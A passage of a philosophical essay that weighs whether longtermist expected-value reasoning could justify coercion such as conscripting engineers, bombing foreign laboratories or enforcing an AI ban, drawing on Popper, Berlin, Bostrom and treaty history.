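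*Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, a forum post, calls such cases a classic objection to every form of consequentialism. It adds that good policies, such as strong arms control, might cut existential risk by 1% to 10%, so nobody has to defend acting on tiny probabilities. Consequentialists do face similar objections when they would kill one person to save five. But in that case the five certainly live, whereas 999,999 out of a million attacks like the one on Germany would destroy a country for nothing. And even if a whole programme cuts the risk by 1%, a single decision within it usually does far less. Imprisoning one more engineer, for example, probably has only a tiny chance of making any difference.

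### The price of ignoring long shots

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that a small chance of a large enough prize is better than a guaranteed benefit, however small the chance and however good the benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept a fanatical view.

Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. The philosopher Émile Torres, in the Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), presents this as a choice between two buttons. One would save a million living people, and the other would make the 10¹⁴ future lives very slightly more likely. Torres says Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin to choose, and hopes the reader wouldn't.

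It is hard to say what is wrong with fanaticism. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying woman who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering tickets with ten times as many years and 99.9% of the previous probability. The first trade seems good, and each later one seems just as good. But after 50,000 trades, her chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

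She can avoid this in two ways, and both are hard to defend. She can refuse one of the trades, but then she must think that no prize, however large, is worth a tiny reduction in her chances. Or she can say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the final ticket is worse than the first, which leaves her with no stable way to rank the tickets.

The simplest way to consistently refuse bets on small chances of vast value is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra lives add less and less as the total approaches it. But then the value of a new life depends on how many good lives there have already been. Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism partly by raising this kind of problem. Someone who rejects fanaticism might have to study how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing between two charities, even though neither charity can affect the Egyptians.

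In *How to neglect the long term* (2023), Wilkinson extends the challenge to critics of longtermism, the view that in some of our most important decisions the best option is whichever is best for the far future. Many critics say this view would be false even if we had excellent ways of helping future people. Suppose we can either give eight billion present people a well-being of 80 each and a trillion future people 50, or give the present people 60 and a different trillion future people 80. The second outcome has a higher total, a higher average and less inequality. A critic who denies that it is better must reject the principle that an outcome is better if it is ahead in all three respects.

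Wilkinson acknowledges that the critic can appeal to the non-identity problem, since the second outcome is worse for everyone now alive and better for nobody. But he thinks denying longtermism so firmly probably has greater drawbacks than accepting it. He advises critics to dispute empirical claims instead, such as the claim that anyone can reliably improve the distant future. He assumes that any particular attempt to do so has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

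Longtermism, as Wilkinson understands it, is a claim about which prospects are better, so someone can accept that a tiny chance of a vast future is extremely valuable and still deny that the president is permitted to bomb Germany. They can also doubt whether the president knows what the chance is.

### When nobody knows the sign

No intelligence agency could have good evidence that a stranger's chance of destroying the world is one in a million rather than one in a billion. More seriously, the agency could easily be wrong about whether an attack would lower the risk or raise it. If it were uncertain only about the size of the benefit, this might not matter, since a billionth of 10³⁰ lives is still 10²¹ lives.

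Philosophers call this ignorance about the long-run effects of our actions cluelessness. Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form from a troubling one. In the harmless form, an everyday act such as the drive for milk might lead to the birth of a tyrant centuries later, but staying at home is just as likely to do so, and the driver can ignore the possibility. In the troubling form, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no good way to weigh them against each other.

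Conscripting engineers is a harder case. It might speed up the settlement of space, but it might also accustom governments to forced labour or frighten rival states into hurrying. Suppose reasonable estimates of its effect on humanity's chance of a good future range from a loss of three in a million to a gain of five in a million. The midpoint is a gain of one in a million, which is worth 10²⁴ lives if the future holds 10³⁰. If the estimates instead ranged from a loss of five to a gain of three, the midpoint would be a loss of 10²⁴ lives. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between these ranges, so whether the programme's expected value is vastly positive or vastly negative depends on little more than a guess.

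One response is to use the best guess anyway, because the government has to do something. Another is to say that neither option is better for the distant future, and to decide by the foreseeable effects. The second response favours leaving the engineers alone, since coercion would certainly take years of freedom from a few thousand of them. But it is awkward for a defender of the total view, who believes that the distant effects matter far more than the foreseeable ones and can't set them aside merely because they are hard to estimate.

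Cluelessness doesn't show that inaction is safe, either. The long-run effects of the government leaving the engineers alone are just as hard to predict. So a consequentialist who wants a general reason not to coerce people can't rely on ignorance of the far future alone, but she can find a reason in the kinds of mistake people tend to make.

### Why consequentialists keep to rules

Many consequentialists advise people not to harm others even when doing so seems likely to do good. Yudkowsky, who supports a worldwide ban on advanced AI, has argued that humans run on "corrupted hardware". Our ancestors gained from taking power while sincerely believing they did it for the good of the tribe, so we inherited minds that find such reasons convincing. He therefore thinks people should be suspicious when they conclude that the greater good requires them to seize power or kill someone. He accepts that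 the ends could justify the means for a perfect reasoner, but thinks that people who know their own weaknesses will do better by keeping to rules against harm.

Chappell, who argued that our duties depend partly on how much is at stake, gives similar advice. He distinguishes what makes an act right from how people should make decisions. A utilitarian can hold that only well-being ultimately matters and still expect to do more good by being honest and respecting people's rights than by calculating in each case whether a violation would increase well-being.

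An official who judges most cases correctly can still be wrong most of the times she approves coercion. Suppose that coercion is warranted in 1 case out of 100, and that she approves it in 95% of the warranted cases and 5% of the others. In 10,000 cases, she would approve coercion in 95 of the 100 warranted cases and 495 of the 9,900 unwarranted ones. Only about 16% of her 590 approvals would be correct.

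The result depends heavily on how often coercion is warranted and how often the official approves it when it is not. In every row of the table, she recognises 95% of the warranted cases.

| How often coercion is warranted | Unwarranted cases she approves | Share of her approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 68% |
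| 1 in 2 | 5% | 95% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones, but they help explain why the same official can deserve trust on taxes but not on mass imprisonment. Taxes for research are often justified, so when she approves one, she is quite likely to be right. If mass imprisonment is hardly ever justified, most of her approvals of it will be mistakes, even if she is no worse at judging those cases.

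Suppose each correct use of coercion gains one unit of value and each mistaken use loses one. In the 10,000 cases, an official who trusts her own judgment gains 95 units and loses 495, for a net loss of 400. An official who never coerces anyone misses those gains but also avoids the losses, so she ends at zero. Trusting one's judgment is the better policy only if a correct use gains more than about 5.2 times what a mistaken one loses.

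Coercion that can affect the whole future when it succeeds can also affect the whole future when it goes wrong. A mistaken attack on Germany, for example, might start a war that ends humanity. A defender of coercion therefore can't show that the 5.2-times threshold is easy to exceed just by pointing out that the gains are astronomical, because making both the gains and the losses a trillion times larger doesn't change their ratio.

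The official in the example knows only that breaking the rule seems better to her, and when it does, she is usually wrong. Critics of rules have long asked why anyone should obey a rule when she knows that breaking it would be better, but the official doesn't have that knowledge. If better evidence reduced her error rate from 5% to 1%, she would be right about half the times that breaking the rule seemed better, and still better evidence could justify an exception. Larger stakes alone could not justify one, because they make it more important to judge correctly but don't make her more likely to do so.

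If anything, large stakes may make her judgment worse. An official who believes that 10³⁰ lives depend on her plan has a powerful reason to silence people who might find mistakes in it. She may also enjoy her new authority without realising that this affects her. In a New Statesman essay, Torres mentions the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, a committed longtermist whom an American jury later convicted of fraud. It is hard to say whether his ideals or ordinary ambition led him to commit fraud, and if Yudkowsky is right about human minds, Bankman-Fried may not know either.

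### One mistaken agent is enough

Being careful is not enough to prevent mistakes if many people can act alone. Imagine ten states that could each destroy a foreign laboratory they suspect of building a dangerous weapon. The laboratory is harmless, but each state studies the evidence independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to attack. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one attacks.

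Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if no state is reckless or malicious. The state that attacks will usually be the one that most overestimates the danger, and the other nine can't prevent the attack by judging well. With twenty states, the chance of a mistaken attack is 88%.

The obvious remedy is for each state to ask what the others think. If they attacked only when at least six of the ten were in favour, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to about 1 in 7,000. Even without a vote, a state can learn from the others' restraint. Suppose each state judges correctly 90% of the time, whether or not an attack is warranted, and that there was a 50% chance an attack was warranted before anyone looked at the evidence. A state that favours attacking should be 90% confident that it is right if it doesn't know what the others think.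 If it learns that two other states considered attacking and decided against it, its confidence should fall to 10%.

A majority vote works as a safeguard only if the ten states make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same false report, they will tend to be wrong together, and the vote adds very little protection. The president in Haggstrom's example might consult a dozen advisers who all rely on a single informant in Berlin.

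Requiring too much agreement is also dangerous. Suppose the laboratory is about to release something lethal, and each state independently has a 90% chance of recognising this. If the attack needs the consent of all ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one will mistakenly block it. Bostrom and his colleagues' argument therefore counts against acting alone, but it doesn't support giving everyone a veto.

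The unilateralist's curse applies to developers too. If ten laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is again a 65% chance that at least one releases it. People who want an enforced ban can therefore cite the curse as a reason not to let laboratories decide for themselves. But they can't consistently also say that any state convinced of the danger may bomb a laboratory on its own authority, since that would expose the world to the same kind of mistake.

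### Blueprints and broken eggs

The calculations so far treat an official's mistakes as accidents. An older criticism of politics that pursues an ideal future is that it makes certain mistakes likely and then prevents people from correcting them. In *Utopia and Violence*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1948) argued that the trouble begins with a plausible view of rationality. We act rationally when we choose good means to our ends, so it seems that politicians must choose an ideal society before they can act sensibly, and then need a blueprint for reaching it.

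Popper thinks this leads to violence step by step. Science can't determine which ideal is the right one, so people who disagree about it are much like followers of rival religions. Each side must convert its rivals or crush them. Reaching the ideal takes a long time, and people's ideas will change along the way, especially during upheaval. If they adopt a different goal halfway, the sacrifices made so far may have taken them in the wrong direction. The planners can prevent this only by suppressing criticism and stamping out competing views. Because nobody may question the plan, the planners have to be treated as if they knew everything.

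A compulsory programme to settle the galaxy fits this description well. People disagree about whether a galaxy full of humans is worth having, and the work might take thousands of years. If a later generation lost interest, the engineers would have been conscripted for nothing, so the planners would have a motive to control what later generations believe.

Popper accepts some ambitious reforms, and he sees no reason why an international police force could not suppress aggression between states. But his rule is that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", and he recommends fighting concrete evils, such as poverty and disease, instead of pursuing abstract goods. He thinks people can agree about concrete evils much more easily, because they meet the victims every day.

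A ban on a dangerous technology passes part of Popper's test because it is meant to stop people from being killed, which almost everyone agrees is bad, and doesn't require agreement on what an ideal society looks like. But the catastrophe hasn't happened, so nobody can meet its victims. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about whether a particular machine would cause it, and officials who are sure of the answer may be tempted to silence those who doubt it, as Popper's planners are.

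The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (2014) gives a related warning in *A Message to the 21st Century*, a short statement of his beliefs that he wrote for a 1994 ceremony in Toronto. He thinks we can't have everything we want, in theory or in practice, because good things conflict. In his view, people who deny this and pursue one supreme ideal will end up coercing others and then killing them, which they justify by saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Berlin says the omelette never appears, and eventually they forget about it and just go on breaking eggs.

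Expected-value reasoning about a vast future can produce the same pattern. Suppose a government imprisons a thousand engineers and its programme fails. The 10³⁰ lives could still be gained, so unless the failure makes the government much less confident, the calculation that justified imprisoning the first thousand will justify imprisoning another thousand. People eventually give up on an ordinary project, such as building a bridge, because the losses exceed anything they could hope to gain, but no realistic loss can exceed an astronomical possible gain.

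Torres uses this tradition against longtermism. In the New Statesman essay, Torres, a former longtermist, says that longtermism shares two ingredients with utopian movements that turned violent: a vision of a future with infinite or astronomical value, and a broadly utilitarian belief that the end can justify the means. In Current Affairs, Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, are "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. Someone who saw them that way might not be much troubled by causing another.

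The philosopher Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, shares some of this concern in *The Hinge of History* (2021). He warns that thinking about everything in terms of extinction can make present problems seem trivial while providing a rationale for almost anything that improves humanity's chances of surviving. He compares this to the way Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and the Nazis used the idea of a "Thousand-Year Reich" to justify theirs. Singer does not suggest that anyone now writing about the long-term future would approve of atrocities, but he says that Marx never imagined a government would terrorise its people in his name.

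### Reformers also promised a better future

Nearly every reformer has appealed to a better future, including the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's right to vote. To find out whether such appeals are dangerous, we would have to compare how often movements that made them turned violent with how often other movements did. We can't show that the appeals are dangerous by listing violent utopians, just as we couldn't show that coffee causes murder by finding that most murderers drink it. Many atrocities also owe more to hatred of outsiders than to hopes for distant generations. The Nazis talked about the next thousand years, but their beliefs about race determined whom they killed.

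One reader of Singer's column replies that his argument proves too much. When the young Singer was campaigning for farm animals, someone could have warned him that concern for billions of suffering creatures might one day be used to excuse genocide, and he would surely have carried on. Another asks why we should group longtermism with utopian ideologies when we could equally group it with movements that extended moral concern to people whom others had ignored.

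Torres can answer that the danger comes from combining the two ingredients. An abolitionist who hoped for a better world but refused to murder for it had only one of them. This is a good answer, but it limits Torres's objection, because many longtermists also refuse to murder. *Remarks about longtermism*, another forum post, accuses Torres of confusing longtermism with one kind of technological utopianism. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* adds that longtermists need not be utilitarians, and that they give high priority to peace and disarmament.

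Longtermism could be dangerous and still be true. If the history of utopian violence casts doubt on any premise of the argument for coercion, it is Effect, the claim that coercion would raise expected value once we count all its harms. One of those harms is that the people in charge may be wrong and may stop anyone from telling them so. A defender of the total view should care about this more than most people do, because on her view such mistakes could lead to the loss of 10³⁰ lives.

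Haggstrom has complained that Torres's citations of his work misleadingly suggest he opposes longtermism. The German example is compatible with longtermism, since a president could care about all those future lives and still refuse to launch the missiles because she doubts the CIA's estimate and her own judgment in a crisis. She should be just as wary if her advisers are certain that a foreign laboratory is about to kill everyone.

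Singer recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also benefit people now and in the near future. He thinks that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to reduce the risk as almost anything else. Several readers find that hard to believe, since research aimed directly at a particular danger would probably reduce it more. Either way, his approach still does some good if the forecast about the distant future is wrong, because pupils will still have gained an education, whereas an engineer will have spent five years in prison for nothing.

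Distrust of one's own judgment can also go too far. A reader of Singer's column points out that failing to act can itself be atrocious, citing the rich countries that did not intervene in the Rwandan genocide. A rule against all use of force would also have kept them out. But in Rwanda the killing had already begun and people could see it happening, so a government could have sent soldiers without relying on a one-in-a-million estimate or a theory about the next billion years.

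## Would coercion bring the value about, and who could authorise it?

Benefits can justify coercion only if coercion would produce them. A government that conscripts engineers may get worse rockets, and if a government bans a dangerous machine, someone else may build it in secret. Even a plan that would work needs someone with the authority to impose it, and most of the people it affects may live in other countries or in future centuries.

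### What forced speed has achieved

The Soviet Union imprisoned engineers to get more out of them. Its prison design bureaus, where convicts worked on aircraft and weapons, produced good engineering, including the Tu-2 bomber. But the state also nearly killed Sergei Korolev, the rocket engineer who later put it ahead in space. The police arrested him in 1938 and sent him to a gold mine in the Far East, where he came close to death, before moving him to a prison bureau. After his release he led the team that launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957.

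Threats work best when the person making them can measure the result. A guard can count the bricks a prisoner lays, but he can't tell whether a physicist who has made no progress is lazy or has a hard problem. If officials measure the wrong thing, people will produce that instead of what the officials want. In 1958 the Chinese government set out to double steel production in a single year. Villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces to meet their quotas, but much of the metal they made was useless. The steel drive was part of the Great Leap Forward, which took labour away from farms and helped cause a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

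Milder coercion, such as taxation, has a better record. The United States built the first atomic bomb in about three years and landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. Taxes paid for both projects. The army drafted some of the bomb's technicians, but most of the scientists and engineers worked for wages. A government in a hurry can often hire the people it needs, so the case for conscription depends on how much speed it would add beyond what wages can buy.

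But reaching one milestone early may not bring the later ones forward. For example, nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. The figure of ten trillion lives a second applies only if all of later history, including settlement, happens earlier. If a compulsory programme achieves an early landing and then loses its funding, settlement may start no sooner than it would have without the programme, in which case the programme would gain none of those lives.

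Such programmes can also continue after the original reason for them has gone. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined because they feared that Hitler would get one first. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. They tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. A state that uses coercion to speed up a technology may gain a few years but also start an arms race, which on the total view can easily destroy more value than those years add.

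### How a ban can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause in AI development, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve developers evading a ban. Work may go underground or move to less cooperative states, and the developers who continue are then likely to be less scrupulous than those who stopped.

Suppose a technology carries a 10% risk of extinction without a ban. A ban that held would cut this to 5%, but one that drove the work into secret laboratories would raise it to 15%. If the ban has an 80% chance of holding, it lowers the overall risk to 7%. If it has only a 30% chance, it raises the risk to 12%. People who agree about how dangerous the technology is could therefore still disagree about the ban because they disagree about whether it would hold.

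Governments may also exempt their own armed forces from a ban. Research would then shift from civilian to military laboratories, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. He thinks the military might be less competent at making AI safe, and that a small group might more easily use the technology to seize power.

States that join an international ban may still cheat, and a false accusation of cheating can be as dangerous as cheating. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 after claiming that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles.

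If the ban covers AI systems but computers and algorithms keep improving, developers will be able to make a sudden leap when it ends. Bostrom thinks that could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. A ban that comes too early may also seem pointless, which would make people less willing to accept a later one that would do more good.

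Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures. Each also needs to be compared with what would happen without a ban. For instance, armies may take over AI research anyway, and then a military exemption would make less difference. His list is a good reason to ask supporters of coercion how the ban would work, but it can't establish that leaving developers alone would be safer.

### What treaties have stopped

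The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is probably the most successful enforced ban on a technology. Its 193 member states must declare their stockpiles, destroy them and admit inspectors. In July 2023 the organisation that runs the inspections confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. That total excludes any weapons they did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017.

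The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors, did much worse. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Other governments learned the programme's true scale only after scientists began to defect in 1989.

Nuclear arms control falls somewhere in between. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused, since many of its members never wanted a bomb.

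In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) challenge the common assumption that nobody can stop a militarily useful technology. They cite the United States' attempt during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and so disrupt its enemy's supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. The example is only modest evidence against the assumption, because armies may have had little reason to continue with a method of doubtful value.

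All of these treaties restrict weapons, which most states are glad to see their enemies give up. A ban on superintelligence would also block a possible cure for ageing, so states would be more tempted to cheat. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, which makes such projects easier for inspectors to detect. But Bostrom worries that a pause might hold until dangerous AI can run on ordinary consumer computers, and that nobody could control it after that.

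### A pause that nobody ends

A ban that nobody evades might last too long. Bostrom compares the officials in charge to a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water, wanting to swim but never at this moment. A constant discount rate could explain her behaviour only if it were about 50% a minute, which would be absurd in any other decision. A committee that always preferred next year to this year could likewise postpone a launch for ever, even if every member wanted it to happen eventually.

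The same thing could happen even with consistent officials. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait twenty years. After twenty years, their replacements have the same reasons to wait another twenty. This is less of a worry if safety research keeps lowering the risk, because each new group then gains less by waiting. Bostrom also expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay, unless a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. But a ban that nobody can evade probably requires such an international body. Supporters must therefore choose between weak enforcement, which lets the least careful developers continue, and strong enforcement, which may leave nobody able to start again.

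The inspectors and police could also become a danger. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority. Temporary powers then often become permanent. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp regard it as a foundation of the country's present surveillance network. They also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. But this could be because badly run governments both save fewer people and declare more emergencies.

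Cremer and Kemp's nuclear example is closer to a ban on dangerous technology. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. It also led to much greater secrecy, which they say weakened democratic control of the armed forces without clearly doing much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

In the worst case, the whole world could end up under a totalitarian government that never falls, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Past tyrannies often fell because foreign armies defeated them, or because their citizens could see that people elsewhere lived better. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its citizens could not compare their lives with those of people in freer countries. In *The freedom of future people*, Schmidt (2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that centralising political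 power across the world makes lasting totalitarian rule more likely. Schmidt also mentions the fear that advanced AI could let a dictator's power outlast his life.

Suppose a ban would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, but that its enforcers might set up a permanent tyranny. The ban raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 95%. If q is the chance of tyranny, given that humanity survives, and L is the share of the future's value that a tyranny would destroy, the ban is worth having only if

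95 × (1 − qL) > 90, or qL < 5.3%

The table gives the chance of tyranny above which the ban does more harm than good.

| How good the future would be under the tyranny | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny |
|---|---|
| Half as good as a free future | 10.5% |
| A tenth as good | 5.8% |
| Worth nothing | 5.3% |
| As bad as a free future would be good | 2.6% |

Supporters can reply that a race to build superintelligence might also end in tyranny, so only the additional risk counts against the ban. Barnett and Scher, who work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, favour an international halt but rate its risk of authoritarian lock-in as medium. They rate that risk as high if the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide, and they expect such a race to carry a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI too. These ratings are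 their own judgments. Still, if even people who want a halt see a medium risk of lock-in, anyone who designs one should plan from the start how to end it.

### Laboratories, states and treaties

The chance that a pause becomes permanent depends partly on who imposes it. Bostrom compares three possibilities.

| Who imposes the pause | Whom it binds | What ends it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading laboratory | Only itself | A rival catches up | It is too short to help much |
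| One government | Developers in its territory | A change in the law | Military exemptions and abuse of power at home |
| States acting under a treaty | Every state that joins | Agreement among the members | It becomes permanent, or work moves to states outside it |

A laboratory that pauses its own work coerces nobody, so it needs no special authority. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it requires no inspectors and ends by itself, but he thinks any lead the front-runner now has is only a few months. A private group that tried to stop other developers by force would have no authority over them. It would also be subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which the group that acts is likely to be the one that most overestimates the danger.

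A government has a better claim to coerce its own citizens, at least if they can vote it out of office, but it has no such claim over foreigners. If it bans a technology at home, those burdened by the ban can punish it at the next election, but if it bombs a foreign laboratory, the people it bombs can't. Forcing development to go faster raises the same problem, because a failed launch would kill people all over the world who could not vote against the government responsible.

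A treaty removes part of this difficulty. States that join accept inspections and penalties, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do. But the hard cases are states that refuse to join. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force against a state that threatens peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto it. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, are both permanent members. The Council could therefore act against a small country that defied a ban, but not against the two states most likely to build a superintelligence.

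### How long the AI proposals would wait

The options under discussion for slowing AI in 2026 range from a voluntary pause of a few months to an enforced ban with no fixed end.

| Option | Voluntary or enforced? | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses its lead for safety work | Voluntary | A few months at present |
| The United States and China suspend large training runs | By agreement, perhaps with inspectors | Limited, but with no set length |
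| The AI Futures Project's plan | Partly enforced, with compulsory transparency for laboratories | Until 2040 |
| An international halt, as Barnett and Scher propose | Enforced, partly through controls on chips | Until developers can show that it is safe to resume, perhaps decades |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Enforced by states | No fixed end |

Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually and suggest preparing for it with a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

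Longer delays need larger reductions in extinction risk to justify them to people now alive. If superintelligence were ready today and would end ordinary deaths, a ten-year ban would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 8 percentage points, a ban until 2040 by about 11, and a thirty-year halt by about 23. These figures fall if the technology would have taken years to arrive anyway, because the ban then causes less of the delay.

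Barnett and Scher want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development if they later decide to. They say it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop. The plan's advantage is that governments could wait for better evidence before using much force. But an authority that can shut down any large computing project could also shut down its critics' projects, so the switch is more controversial than they suggest.

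### Should voters decide?

Cremer and Kemp think the public should decide which risks humanity takes. They complain that research on existential risk depends too much on the values of a small, wealthy group that hopes for a vast technological future, and that most people probably don't share this hope. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss proposals for reducing risk, and they would enact policies only with the wider public's approval.

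Cremer and Kemp give three reasons why everybody should have a say. Everybody has a stake in humanity's survival, groups of people who think differently tend to make better decisions, and voters are likely to reject extreme plans. Cremer and Kemp find it almost inconceivable that a diverse group of citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for an infinitesimal improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

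The second reason rests partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with mathematics and computer simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group whose members are individually better but more alike. It is hard to know how well this applies to questions most citizens know very little about, such as whether an untested machine will kill everyone. In support of the third reason, Cremer and Kemp observe that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that the public has little desire to use nuclear weapons. But an elected legislature passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. Cremer and Kemp could fairly answer that a frightened country had no time in those weeks for the careful discussion they recommend, but a government that believes extinction is close may not allow time for it either.

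Democratic approval also can't replace the consent of the people who are coerced. If 60% of a country votes to conscript its engineers, the engineers are still being coerced. A vote is a useful check on officials who may be mistaken or corrupt, so it helps with Effect. It does much less for Permission, because a side-constraint protects people from majorities as well as from officials.

Voters may also neglect people who can't vote yet. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, explore the view that we should give significant weight to very long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. An earlier version, Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* (2022), argues that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. That seems plausible, since an institution can last for centuries and have far more resources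 than a single donor. Barrett and Schmidt distinguish targeted reforms from broad ones, and urgent reforms from patient ones. An enforced ban on one technology is targeted and urgent, whereas improving schools or courts is broad and patient. Someone can therefore agree that governments should plan much further ahead without supporting a ban.

Gregory and Maheshwari argue in a forum post that this kind of politics is incompatible with democracy because it requires institutions that voters can't abolish, such as expert panels that can overrule elected officials, and decisions that only a 90% majority can reverse. Slightly more than a tenth of voters could then keep a law in force forever, on the grounds that they speak for trillions of people who don't exist yet. The objection is convincing against institutions like these, but a government can also give weight to the far future through ordinary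 laws that the next parliament can repeal.

An ordinary law may not be enough for a ban that has to last for decades, because developers may wait for an election in case the next government repeals it. But a ban that no later government can repeal may never end. One compromise is a ban that expires unless legislators renew it, so that its supporters have to keep persuading them. This isn't a complete safeguard, because legislators may keep renewing the ban. Congress repeatedly renewed several Patriot Act surveillance powers that had expiry dates, although some lapsed in 2020.

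### People who cannot consent

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she will share the risk without having agreed to it. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if it goes well. More generally, they suggest compensating people for risks others impose on them, especially when the victims would be dead and could not be compensated afterwards.

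This principle could be very expensive to follow. Suppose a launch carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and $10,000 would be fair compensation for each person. Paying eight billion people would take $80 trillion, about as much as the world produced in 2017. Developers could promise to pay out of the wealth that a successful launch creates, which Bostrom and colleagues expect to be enormous. But compensating people for a risk doesn't mean they consented to it. If a man secretly plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger, leaving her money doesn't make it acceptable.

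Patients who die while a ban delays a cure would also be dead before anyone could compensate them. People in the distant future can neither consent nor be compensated, whether a government speeds technology up or slows it down.

Perhaps we can ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in the world. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power. If so, people who didn't know their place would be wary of any plan that concentrates power, even if its expected benefits were large. They might still accept strong measures to prevent extinction, because extinction would leave nobody with power over their own life. Bostrom and colleagues want intensive surveillance or a single world authority to be available in case nothing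 milder could prevent a catastrophe.

Schmidt considers what we owe to the freedom of future people, meaning the options they will actually be able to take. If present freedom matters because people differ, change their minds and learn from experiments, then future freedom matters for the same reasons. This argument can justify some restrictions today, such as limits on emissions. But it invites the objection that the freedom of trillions of future people would outweigh ours, so liberals would have to support almost any present coercion that protected it.

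Schmidt replies that present and future freedom usually go together, though he allows for exceptions. Institutions tend to persist, so a government that suspends liberty for one generation may well keep doing so for the next. He mentions the promise that a few years of dictatorship would lead to free communism, which has so far not been fulfilled. Free societies also find and correct their mistakes more easily, and defending them now makes a permanent tyranny less likely. This is a good argument against conscripting engineers, since a state that comes to rely on forced labour may not give it up. It is weaker against a ban that might prevent extinction, because extinction would end everyone's freedom.

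He also separates promoting freedom from respecting it. Reasons to promote freedom favour a longer future with more free people in it. Respecting freedom gives us reason not to interfere with people who exist, but doesn't require us to create anyone. Someone who cares mainly about respect can therefore defend the engineers without denying that a galaxy full of free people would be good.

Courts have already enforced a duty of this kind. Schmidt describes how Germany's Constitutional Court overturned the government's climate plans because they left too many of the emissions cuts to later years, when the restrictions on people's freedom would have had to be much harsher. The ruling is a precedent for coercing people now to protect freedom later. But several of the people who brought the case were young and expected to live under the later restrictions themselves, and nobody in the case asked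 the court to make sure that more people would be born. The court also left it to an elected parliament to write a better law.
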